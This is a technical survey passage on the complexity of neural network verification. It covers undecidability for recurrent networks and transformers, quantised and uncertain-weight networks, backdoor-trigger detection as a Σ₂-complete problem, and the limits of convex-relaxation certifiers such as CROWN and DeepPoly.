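Suppose a network N maps the state of a system to its state one step later. We start from a point x in the input set, compute N(x), N(N(x)) and so on, and ask whether the state ever enters a bad region. Bournez and colleagues study this question for ReLU networks with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The violation problem is NP-complete if the instance includes a step limit T written in unary (as a row of T marks), NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

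NEXP is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and the checker may take exponential time. A limit of one million steps takes a million marks to write in unary but only 20 digits in binary. A checker that must finish in time polynomial in the length of the instance can therefore run the network a million times if the limit is written in unary, but not if it is written in binary. The verifier's work for any particular limit is the same in both encodings. The NEXP result shows that there is no general shortcut for predicting a long run from a short description. This doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

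The proof uses the network to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any algorithm. The machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape of 0s and 1s, and it reads and writes one cell at a time. The network stores a stretch of tape as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The cells 0, 1, 1 become

x = 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 0.484375.

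4x lies between 1 and 2 if the first digit is 1, and between 3 and 4 if it is 3. The function ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it gives the value of the first cell. In this example, 4x = 1.9375, and subtracting the digit 1 leaves 0.9375, which encodes the remaining cells 1, 1. To add a cell at the front, the network adds the new cell's digit to x and divides by 4. Ordinary binary wouldn't work because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so no continuous function can read the first digit.

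One coordinate holds the tape to the left of the machine's current cell. Another holds the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state, and a third is scratch space. An input box also contains points that don't encode any tape, such as 0.6, whose first digit in base 4 is 2. Fractions caused the same problem in the reduction from 3-SAT. A network can't convert these points into valid tapes, because any continuous function from a box to the valid encodings sends every point to the same one. The fourth coordinate is therefore a warning flag. Before the network reads a digit, it checks that 4x is in one of the two allowed ranges. If it isn't, the flag rises above 0 and stays there. A state counts as bad only if the simulated machine has accepted and the flag is still 0.

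For the undecidability result, the input set is a single point that encodes an empty tape, so the only question is whether the run ever reaches the bad region, which is the halting problem. The result relies on exact arithmetic. A standard 64-bit number has room for about 26 base-4 digits, so on real hardware the tape would soon run out. Real hardware also has finitely many possible states, so every run eventually repeats and the question is decidable in principle. Bournez and colleagues expect bounded-time questions to become easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, because reading a tape requires multiplying by 4.

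Placing T copies of N one after another gives an ordinary deep network. The violation problem is therefore NP-complete for feedforward networks with at most four neurons per hidden layer, so limiting the width to four doesn't remove the hardness either. Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify, and the case of two neurons per layer is open.

### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or tanh instead of ReLU. Verifying these networks exactly involves exponentials, and it depends on unproven hypotheses whether any algorithm can do this in general. Bournez and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer yes if some input produces an output within δ of the bad region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable for cases in between. They prove that this version is NP-complete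 for networks with six neurons per hidden layer and any of the common smooth functions.

The tolerance makes short certificates possible. The checker takes a proposed input, computes the output with an error of at most δ/4, and accepts if the result is within 1.5δ of the bad region. It therefore accepts whenever the true output is within δ of the region, since the computed output is then at most 1.25δ away, and rejects whenever the true output is more than 2δ away, since the computed output is then more than 1.75δ away. For the hardness proof, two extra neurons per layer are enough to approximate a ReLU closely, so the width rises from four to six.

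### Transformers and inputs of any length

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, attention heads score pairs of positions, and each position collects information from the others according to these scores. Standard attention uses the softmax function, which gives every position some weight. Theorists often study hard attention, which uses only the top-scoring positions.

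In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given encoder accepts any sequence. An encoder here reads a whole sequence and either accepts or rejects it, as a spam filter does. If accepting counts as the bad output, this is the violation problem with no limit on input length. They prove that this problem is undecidable for encoders with hard attention.

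The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which has a set of tiles, rules about which tiles may be side by side or one below the other, and a required first and last tile. The task is to fill a triangle, which can be any size. The input sequence lists the triangle row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. One attention head finds each tile's neighbor in its row, and another finds the tile below. For a tile at position k in row r, the tile below is at position k + r. For example, position 3 is in row 2, so the tile below it is at position 5. ReLU neurons then check the rules. The tiles can be chosen so that each row describes a computer's memory one step after the row above. A complete triangle then exists exactly when the computer's program halts.

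The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. If sequences have at most n tokens, it becomes decidable, and is NP-complete when n is written in unary and NEXP-complete when n is written in binary. A fixed number of bits also makes it decidable, because an attention head can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, and one can cut pieces out of a very long accepted sequence so that the model still accepts it. If the position codes also repeat regularly, the shortest accepted sequences, if any exist, have at most exponential length, so the problem is in NEXP. With a fixed number of bits and arbitrary position codes, it is NEXP-hard.

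Many language models use masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study masked transformers whose attention heads each attend to a single position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one sequence is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same sequences. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

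The construction also uses tiles, but each tile carries its column number in binary. An attention head can attend to the most recent tile with the same number, which is the tile in the same column of the previous row. With N bits for the number, a small transformer can check rows of 2ᴺ tiles. Rows of this length can describe a counter with 2ⁿ bits that must run through all its values. For n = 10, the counter has 1,024 bits and the shortest accepted sequence has more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. So an unsafe transformer may have no short counterexample, whereas an unsafe ReLU network always has one. EXPSPACE is provably larger than NP and coNP, so neither safety nor unsafety always has a short certificate, whether or not P equals NP.

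### Transformers in use

A deployed model has a maximum context length and stores its numbers in a fixed format. The undecidability theorem needs inputs of unlimited length, and the EXPSPACE theorem needs sequences far longer than any context window, so neither applies directly. A verifier could in principle try every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences.

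The relevant result is the NP-completeness for bounded length. Writing n in unary is reasonable here, because running the model on a full context takes at least n steps anyway. Sälzer and colleagues prove hardness only for hard attention and leave softmax open, but at a fixed length it is easy to see that softmax doesn't help. Take sequences of n tokens that are each 0 or 1, and let the model store the i-th token in the i-th coordinate of a vector. If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every position the weight 1/n, so one head collects all n truth values. The model's ReLU neurons can then evaluate a 3-SAT formula as before, without any risk of fractional inputs. (For unlimited length and unbounded precision, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that verification with softmax attention is undecidable too.)

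A chatbot also reads its own output, so it can write down intermediate steps and use them later. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, note that this ability makes transformers as powerful as Turing machines. Verifying them is therefore undecidable if nothing limits the length of the text.

Jiang and colleagues also show that an undecidable problem can have easy instances. They study C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers can compute, such as whether the brackets in a text match. No algorithm can verify all C-RASP programs, but they handled the paper's benchmarks by translating the programs into the input language of an existing model checker. Finding each program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. However, these were small programs, not trained transformers.

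### Rounded numbers

Some researchers believe that verification is harder with rounding than with exact arithmetic. This belief goes back to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), which proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard for properties that refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and it contains NP and coNP.

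Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that many readers have misunderstood this result. If the network is already stored in a fixed number format, the violation problem is NP-complete, both for linear inequalities and for conditions on bits. Certificates are simpler than with exact arithmetic because the counterexample itself has a known number of digits.

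The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when an instance consists of an exact network, a separate description of the number format and a property that refers to bits. The instance can then specify million-bit numbers by writing the bit width in only 20 binary digits, so an input may be exponentially longer than the instance. The NP-complete case applies to models that run in 8-bit or 32-bit arithmetic.

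### Properties that compare two inputs

A bank may need to show that its risk score never falls when a risk factor rises, a property called monotonicity. Another property, non-interference, means that the output doesn't depend on certain secret inputs. Both compare two runs of the same network but start with a single "for all" over inputs, and Wurm shows that checking them is coNP-complete, like the safety problem.

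The proof for monotonicity starts with a network g that outputs 0 everywhere if a formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 on some input if it is satisfiable. It adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(g(z) − t). If g is always 0, so is the new output. If g(z) = 1 for some z, the output at that z falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. So the new network is monotone (non-decreasing) in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

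Existing verifiers can check non-interference by using two copies of the network that share the public inputs but not the secret ones. Wurm points out that trained networks will usually fail this test, because even a tiny influence from the secret inputs counts as a violation. A more useful requirement is that for every input from one group of people, some input from the other group gives nearly the same output. This requirement combines two different quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", and no known method reduces it to a single quantifier.

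### The polynomial hierarchy and backdoors

The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often their quantifiers alternate. The first level consists of NP ("there exists") and coNP ("for all"). The second level has Σ₂ ("there exists … for all") and Π₂ ("for all … there exists"). For example, the question of whether White has a move in chess that wins against every reply has the Σ₂ form. Most theorists expect every level to contain problems that are not in the level below.

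Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding statements about real numbers with addition, comparisons and k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. A ReLU network can be written as such a statement, with length proportional to the network's size. A problem with k alternating blocks of quantifiers over inputs is therefore at most at level k. The NP proof that guesses an activation pattern is the case with one block.

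Backdoor detection is on the second level. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally until a picture contains a certain patch, called the trigger, and then always picks the attacker's chosen class. The question is

∃ patch τ ∀ image x: the network assigns x with patch τ to the chosen class.

Wurm proves that this is Σ₂-complete if each value in the patch comes from a finite list. The proof takes a formula in 3-SAT form and divides its variables between the patch and the rest of the image. The network counts the true clauses and picks the chosen class if at least one clause is false. A trigger is then a setting of the patch variables that makes the formula false for every setting of the other variables.

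If a trigger exists, showing it to a checker isn't enough, because the checker also has to confirm that it works on every image. If no trigger exists, a proof must show that every possible patch fails on some image. Unless NP = coNP, neither answer always has a short certificate. For a patch of 3 by 3 black or white pixels, a verifier can settle the matter with 512 safety questions. With 256 shades of grey there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ patches. Wurm also shows that no clever choice of a polynomial number of robustness questions is enough for every network, unless the hierarchy has far fewer levels than expected. (This is a worst-case result, unlike the cryptographic constructions of backdoors that no efficient test can detect.)

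If the patch can contain any real numbers, the problem is still in Σ₂, but the hardness proof fails. In Wurm's network, the value ½ makes both a variable and its negation count as false. For example, the clause u ∨ ¬u ∨ u is always true, so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger, but ½ is. Many backdoor scanners search over continuous patches, and Wurm suggests this may be one reason they sometimes report triggers nobody planted.

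Wurm's paper is a September 2026 preprint. He discloses that he used a language model to draft some arguments and says he checked every proof himself, but other researchers have had little time to check them.

### Uncertain weights

Radiation, faulty memory and imprecise analog chips can change a network's weights. Suppose each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval, and we ask whether some choice of weights and input gives a bad output. The unknown weights now multiply unknown values, so the constraints are no longer linear. For example, let the input be 1, let the same weight θ, between 1 and 2, appear in two successive layers, and let an output of exactly 2 count as bad. The output is θ², so it is bad only when θ = √2, which is irrational.

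The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to this problem. It lies between NP and PSPACE, and nobody knows whether it is inside the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm proves that the violation problem with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete. This holds even for networks without ReLU neurons, which need only a single linear program when the weights are known. It also holds when the weight intervals are very narrow. The corresponding safety problem for ReLU networks is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ.

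Soltanalian's noise result is about a different question, because its weights are random but known to the verifier. Wurm's result implies that, unless ∃ℝ = NP, verifiers based on mixed-integer linear programs cannot represent uncertain weights exactly with a program of polynomial size. His construction needs weights that appear on two connections, as they do in the convolutional layers of image classifiers. It is not known whether the problem is as hard when each weight appears only once.

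### Counting the violations

One can also ask how many inputs violate a property. The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates that a polynomial-time checker accepts. If inputs can only be 0 or 1, counting violations is #P-complete, by the reduction from 3-SAT. On these inputs, the network s outputs the number of true clauses, so s(x) > m − ½ exactly when x is a satisfying assignment. The satisfiable two-clause example has six satisfying assignments out of eight, so its network has six violations. Counting satisfying assignments is the standard #P-complete problem, and Toda proved in 1991 that a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

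For continuous inputs, it is natural to ask what share of the box violates the property. Wurm expects the counting versions of the problems on the first level to be #P-complete but leaves the proof open.

| Model | Question | Complexity | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU network | Does some input violate the property? | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| ReLU network, four neurons per layer | Does some input violate the property? | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
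| The same network in a loop | Does the state become bad within T steps? | NP-complete (T in unary), NEXP-complete (binary) | Bournez and colleagues |
| The same network in a loop | Does the state ever become bad? | undecidable | Bournez and colleagues |
| Smooth activations, six neurons per layer | Is there a violation, up to a tolerance? | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Encoder with hard attention | Does it accept any sequence? | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
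| Encoder with hard attention | Does it accept a sequence of at most n tokens? | NP-complete (n in unary), NEXP-complete (binary) | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Masked transformer, one position per head | Does it accept any sequence? | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Network stored in a fixed number format | Does some input violate the property? | NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
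| Exact network with a separate number format | Does some input violate a property of bits? | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| ReLU network | Is it monotone? Does it ignore secret inputs? | coNP-complete | Wurm |
| ReLU network | Is there a trigger with values from a finite list? | Σ₂-complete | Wurm |
| ReLU network with uncertain weights | Do some weights and some input give a bad output? | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm |
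| ReLU network with 0/1 inputs | How many inputs violate the property? | #P-complete | reduction from 3-SAT |

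## What do fast certifiers give up?

If P ≠ NP, every fast and sound certifier has to answer "unknown" for some safe networks. How often this happens depends on how the certifier simplifies the network. Most fast certifiers use a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of values that the neurons can take with a larger convex set. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If a moderate number of linear inequalities describe the larger set, linear programming can quickly find the largest output over it. If that output is acceptable, the network is safe, because the larger set contains all the values that the neurons can take. If it isn't, the bad output may come from a point that no input produces, so the certifier answers "unknown".

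### From intervals to triangles

The coarsest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. For the absolute-value network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], it proves only f(x) ≤ 2, because it does not account for the two neurons sharing an input.

The triangle relaxation keeps a link between each neuron's output v and its weighted sum z. Suppose we know that z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Then

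v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU graph of v against z consists of two line segments that meet at (0, 0). The third inequality keeps v on or below the line joining their other ends, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together, the three inequalities describe the triangle with corners at these three points, which is the smallest convex set that contains both segments. A stable neuron needs no triangle because either v = z or v = 0 for every z between l and u.

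In the absolute-value network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives f(x) ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum.

The triangles still contain points that no input reaches. At x = 0 both neurons output 0, but the relaxation allows each any output up to ½. This doesn't loosen the upper bound here, because the true maximum is 1 anyway. But it does for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a toy example from Mao and colleagues that always outputs 0. At x = 0 the relaxation allows ½ for the first neuron and 0 for the second, so the best upper bound it can prove is ½.

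The gap between the triangle's top edge and the ReLU function is largest at z = 0, where it is u·|l|/(u + |l|). This is ½ for a range from −1 to 1 and 0.05 for a range from −0.1 to 0.1, so narrow ranges make the relaxation much tighter. But the certifier has to compute each neuron's l and u from a relaxation of the earlier layers, so any looseness in that relaxation makes the later triangles larger.

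### Passing linear bounds backwards

Solving linear programs for every neuron gives the most accurate l and u, but it is slow. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) estimate in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that doing this for a network with 10,000 neurons on ten test images would take about 100,000 linear programs, or 11 days on one processor.

Most fast certifiers avoid this by giving each unstable neuron one upper line and one lower line. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is v ≥ αz for some α between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with α = u/(u − l). CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) use α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This choice leaves the smaller area between the lines. The two methods have different origins but compute the same bounds.

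The certifier then works backwards from the output. Take a network with two hidden layers,

v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(−x), v₃ = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − ½), output y = v₃ − v₁,

where x again lies between −1 and 1. We already know that v₁ + v₂ is between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum of the third neuron is between −½ and ½. Its upper line is v₃ ≤ ½(v₁ + v₂ − ½) + ¼, which simplifies to ½v₁ + ½v₂. Substituting this into the output gives

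y ≤ ½v₂ − ½v₁.

The coefficient of v₂ is positive, so the certifier replaces v₂ by its upper line, (1 − x)/2. The coefficient of v₁ is negative, so the certifier replaces v₁ by its lower line, which is 0 in CROWN and DeepPoly. This gives y ≤ ¼ − ¼x, which is at most ½ on the interval. The bound is exact, since y = ½ at x = −1. Fast-Lin's lower line, v₁ ≥ x/2, gives a bound of ¾, and interval arithmetic gives 1½.

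The method gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it adds up all the coefficients of v₁ before replacing v₁. In a large network, each step is a matrix multiplication and requires no linear programming. For a box of radius ε around x⁰, the maximum of the final linear function is its value at x⁰ plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Each layer's ranges require their own backward pass, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

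### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many certifiers of this kind. Some relaxed the neurons, as above. Others chose a multiplier for each constraint in the network, as in Farkas' lemma, and every choice gave a valid bound. Salman and colleagues showed that both groups fit into one framework. For given ranges l and u, the best multipliers give exactly the same bound as the linear program with all the triangles, even when one applies them to the original network without relaxing its neurons first. So on ReLU networks, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than that linear program does with the same ranges.

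Salman and colleagues computed the ceiling exactly to find out how good it is, including solving the linear programs for the range of every neuron. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or small color photos (CIFAR-10). Some were fully connected, with one to nine hidden layers, and others were convolutional. Each was trained in the ordinary way, on inputs that an attack had altered (adversarial training), or with a method designed to make the network easy to certify.

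One experiment measured the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies for at least one allowed change. An attack gives a lower bound on this number and a certifier gives an upper bound. A mixed-integer solver with a time limit of one hour narrowed it down further. These results are for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Attack: at least | Mixed-integer solver | Exact triangle bound: at most | Fast bound: at most |
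| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the third row, the network is vulnerable on at most 13.48% of the images, but even the exact triangle bound can't rule out vulnerability on 26.41%. So for at least one image in eight, the network is robust but no method in the framework can prove it.

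In the other experiment, Salman and colleagues computed the certified radius for ten images from each dataset and compared it with the distance at which an attack succeeded. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. It was less than 1.5 times the radius for digit networks trained for certification, and 1.5 to 2 times for the photo networks. Solving the relaxation exactly helped only a little. For one small convolutional network with ordinary training, it raised the average certified radius from 0.0150 to 0.0189, while the attack succeeded at 0.0527. A weak attack could explain part of such a gap, but this seems less likely for small changes, because the attack's figure was close to the solver's for those in the first experiment.

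Salman and colleagues concluded that an inherent barrier limits this whole class of methods, and that faster or more accurate ways of solving the same relaxation won't overcome it. They thought the barrier would matter less for some applications, since developers can train networks for which the relaxation is fairly accurate. They found that the relaxation is loose because it draws each neuron's triangle separately from the others in its layer, because errors in the ranges accumulate from layer to layer, and because every unstable neuron adds some slack.

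### Tighter relaxations

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time but keep track of all its inputs. For the neuron v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives

v ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

The smallest convex set in terms of x₁, x₂ and v instead has two upper limits, v ≤ x₁ and v ≤ 1 − x₂. The triangle's limit is their average, so it is weaker than the two together. The limit v ≤ 1 − x₂ gave the exact upper bound of 1 on the maximum network, x₂ + v, without any splits. With the triangle, the best upper bound is 1.5, when x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

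A neuron with 10 inputs can have up to 1,260 such inequalities, and one with 100 inputs can have up to about 5 × 10³⁰. However, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a linear-time method that finds the inequality a given point violates most, or shows that it violates none. A certifier can therefore start with the triangles, solve the linear program, add inequalities that the solution violates, and solve again. Each added inequality is called a cutting plane because it cuts off a point that no input produces.

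They tested a version of this method, OptC2V, and a faster one, FastC2V, which starts from DeepPoly and replaces some of its upper lines. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified, with the average time per image. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound method could certify more.

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangles, linear program | FastC2V | OptC2V | Attack failed |
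| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, fully connected 6×100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 279 (9 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| Digits, fully connected 9×200 | 259 (6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 652 (7 s) | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| Photos, small convolutional | 359 (3 s) | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

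On six of the seven networks in the full comparison, FastC2V certified more images than the linear program with triangles, in much less time. So the barrier Salman and colleagues found doesn't apply to every fast method. But on the two fully connected networks in the table, even OptC2V left more than 380 images undecided.

In 2019, Singh and colleagues proposed k-ReLU, which relaxes up to k unstable neurons of a layer together. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for example, the two neurons always have the same output. A joint relaxation includes the equation v₁ = v₂, which is enough to prove that the network outputs 0. Separate triangles can't prove this. But k-ReLU doesn't help with x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), because this network has only one unstable neuron. kPoly, a certifier based on k-ReLU, certified 441 images on the 6×100 network and 506 on the 9×200 network, about as many as OptC2V.

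Semidefinite relaxations, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied to ReLU networks in 2018, start from an exact description of a neuron:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v(v − z) = 0.

The equation forces v to be either 0 or z, but it contains products of unknowns, which linear programming can't handle. The relaxation introduces a new variable for each product of two unknowns and arranges these variables in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every matrix of actual products meets. This can capture relations between neurons that separate triangles leave out, but Salman and colleagues note that the triangle is tighter when a layer has only one neuron. The number of products also grows quickly, to about 500,000 for 1,000 neurons.

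Cutting planes can also link neurons in different layers. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 how to include general cutting planes in backward bound propagation, which lets a certifier use them without solving a full linear program.

### Why the best layer-by-layer relaxation still fails

All these methods become more accurate with more computing time, so experiments can't show whether a sufficiently tight relaxation would always be exact. Mao and colleagues answered this question with a proof. They consider the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time. For each layer, it takes the smallest convex set that contains all combinations of the layer's inputs and outputs, no matter how many inequalities this requires. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons in the first hidden layer:

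p = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

q = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network uses four more ReLU neurons to compute f = |p − 1| + |q − 1|.

The true minimum of f is 1. If p or q is 0, its term alone contributes 1. If both neurons are active, then p + q = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. Neither p nor q can then exceed 1, so f = 2 − p − q ≥ 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | (p, q) | f |
| --- | --- | --- |
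| (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| none | (1, 1) | 0 |

The first and third inputs produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where f would be 0. No input produces (1, 1), since the input halfway between the two gives (½, ½). But the relaxation treats the remaining layers as a separate network that can receive any point in the convex set. It can't exclude (1, 1) by analyzing those layers, so it can't prove a lower bound above 0.

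Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 but leaves the relaxation's bound at 0 or below, so the error has no limit. Mao and colleagues prove that such networks exist for every convex input set with more than one point. The relaxation's range can also be wider than the true range by any factor.

Relaxing all the layers together avoids the problem, but computing that relaxation is as hard as the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing a smaller fraction of consecutive layers together is not always enough, whatever the fraction. They insert layers that merely copy their inputs between the part of the network that computes p and q and the part that computes f. The example has five layers, counting weighted sums and ReLUs separately as they do. Adding 55 copying layers brings the total to 60, so a relaxation that covers 90% of the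 layers at a time covers 54. That is too few to reach from one part to the other, so the point (1, 1) remains.

Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks. They also wrote the proofs in Lean, software that checks each step. The theorem doesn't cover cutting planes or semidefinite relaxations that link neurons across the entire network.

### Two ways to get exact bounds

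We can make the layer-by-layer relaxation exact by adding neurons. In the example, f ranges from 1 to 2. We can feed the output y into two more neurons and compute

c(y) = 1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2).

This equals y whenever y is between 1 and 2, so the network computes the same function as before. For any y at all, the difference between the two ReLU terms lies between 0 and 1. This is a linear inequality about two neurons in the same layer, so a joint relaxation includes it and proves that the new output is between 1 and 2. (In general, separate triangles for the two neurons don't imply it.)

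The same construction works for any network, with two extra neurons per output. However, it requires the exact minimum and maximum of the original network, which are what a verifier is trying to compute, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yield a practical algorithm. It does show that the barrier depends on how a network computes its function, because there is always another network that computes the same function and that a joint relaxation can bound exactly.

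The alternative is to split the input set. The relaxation is exact on a piece if the piece is convex and the set of values it produces remains convex from layer to layer. In the example, three pieces are enough:

| Piece | Values of (p, q) | Minimum of f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| second neuron inactive | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 1 |
| second active, first inactive | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 1 |
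| both active | triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |

None of these sets contains (1, 1). The first piece needs no further split, even though the first neuron is unstable on it. Mao and colleagues prove that a triangle relaxation needs at least as many pieces as the joint relaxation in the worst case, and exponentially more on the maximum network. However, each piece takes far more computation with the joint relaxation. The researchers suggest that branch and bound might benefit from tighter relaxations inside each case. Ferrari and colleagues had found in 2022 that applying a multi-neuron relaxation before branching improved overall performance.

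### How the barrier differs from coNP-hardness

The convex barrier can stop a relaxation on networks that are very easy to verify. In their proof that the error is unbounded, Mao and colleagues use a network that amounts to a single input x between −1 and 1 and the function

f(x) = 2·|ReLU(x + 1) − 1| + 2·|ReLU(x) − ½|.

The function's minimum is 1, but the best layer-by-layer relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0. Yet the function has only three straight pieces, which meet at x = 0 and x = ½, so anyone can find the minimum by checking the ends of each piece.

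Conversely, the same relaxation is exact for every network with one hidden layer, because the output is a linear function of the hidden neurons. A linear function has the same maximum on a set of points as on the smallest convex set containing them. But the safety problem for these networks is coNP-complete, so computing the best relaxation must also be hard. Practical certifiers can therefore only use looser versions.

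The barrier theorem needs no assumption about P and NP, but it limits only methods that rely on convex relaxations of part of the network at a time. Branch and bound avoids this limit by splitting the problem into cases. The hardness theorem applies to every polynomial-time method, but it depends on P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the maximum output of every network to within a fixed error, so unlimited error isn't unique to convex relaxation. Neither theorem shows how many safe networks a given certifier will miss in practice. On the 6×100 network, better inequalities raised the number of certified images from 201 to 429, and the attack results show that at most 413 more could be certified.

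## Can networks be made easy to certify?

People who run a verifier usually take the network as given, but its developer can choose among many networks that compute the same function. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

n₁(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

n₂(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For inputs between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic proves only that the output of n₁ lies between −1 and 2. For n₂ it gives the exact range, 0 to 1, because the outer ReLU removes the impossible negative values. If every useful function had a network like n₂, and developers could find it, they would need only interval arithmetic, the certifier that takes the least computation.

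### Every continuous function, approximately

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that such a network always exists if small errors are acceptable. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any positive number δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds, on every box in the region, are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f. Since a box can be a single point, the network's output is also within δ of f everywhere in the region.

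The construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a network for each slice, with an output between 0 and 1. Suppose f ranges from 0 to 5 and δ is 2, so there are five slices of height 1. On an input box where f lies between 2.2 and 2.7, interval arithmetic gives exactly 1 for the lowest slice and exactly 0 for the highest, because both slices are far from those values. For the three slices in between, it may give only the range from 0 to 1. The five outputs then sum to between 1 and 4, which is within 2 of the true range, and thinner slices give tighter bounds.

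Each slice's network is a sum of bumps, capped at 1. A bump equals 1 on a rectangular block of inputs and falls to 0 just outside it. If f is well above the slice everywhere in the input box, one of the bumps equals 1 on the whole box. Interval arithmetic gives exactly 1 for that bump, and the cap removes whatever the other bumps add.

An approximation is often good enough for a classifier, because small errors in the scores don't change the result when the correct class leads by a clear margin throughout a box. So for any trained network that is robust in this sense, there is another network that has nearly the same scores and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic. Baader and colleagues conclude that if a developer can't find such a network, either the network they trained was too small or the training failed.

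*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions. The proof needs only a function that levels off on both sides, because multiplying its input by a large number makes it close to a step function. ReLU keeps rising on the right, but it can be applied twice, as ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), to get a function that levels off on both sides.

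### What such a network costs

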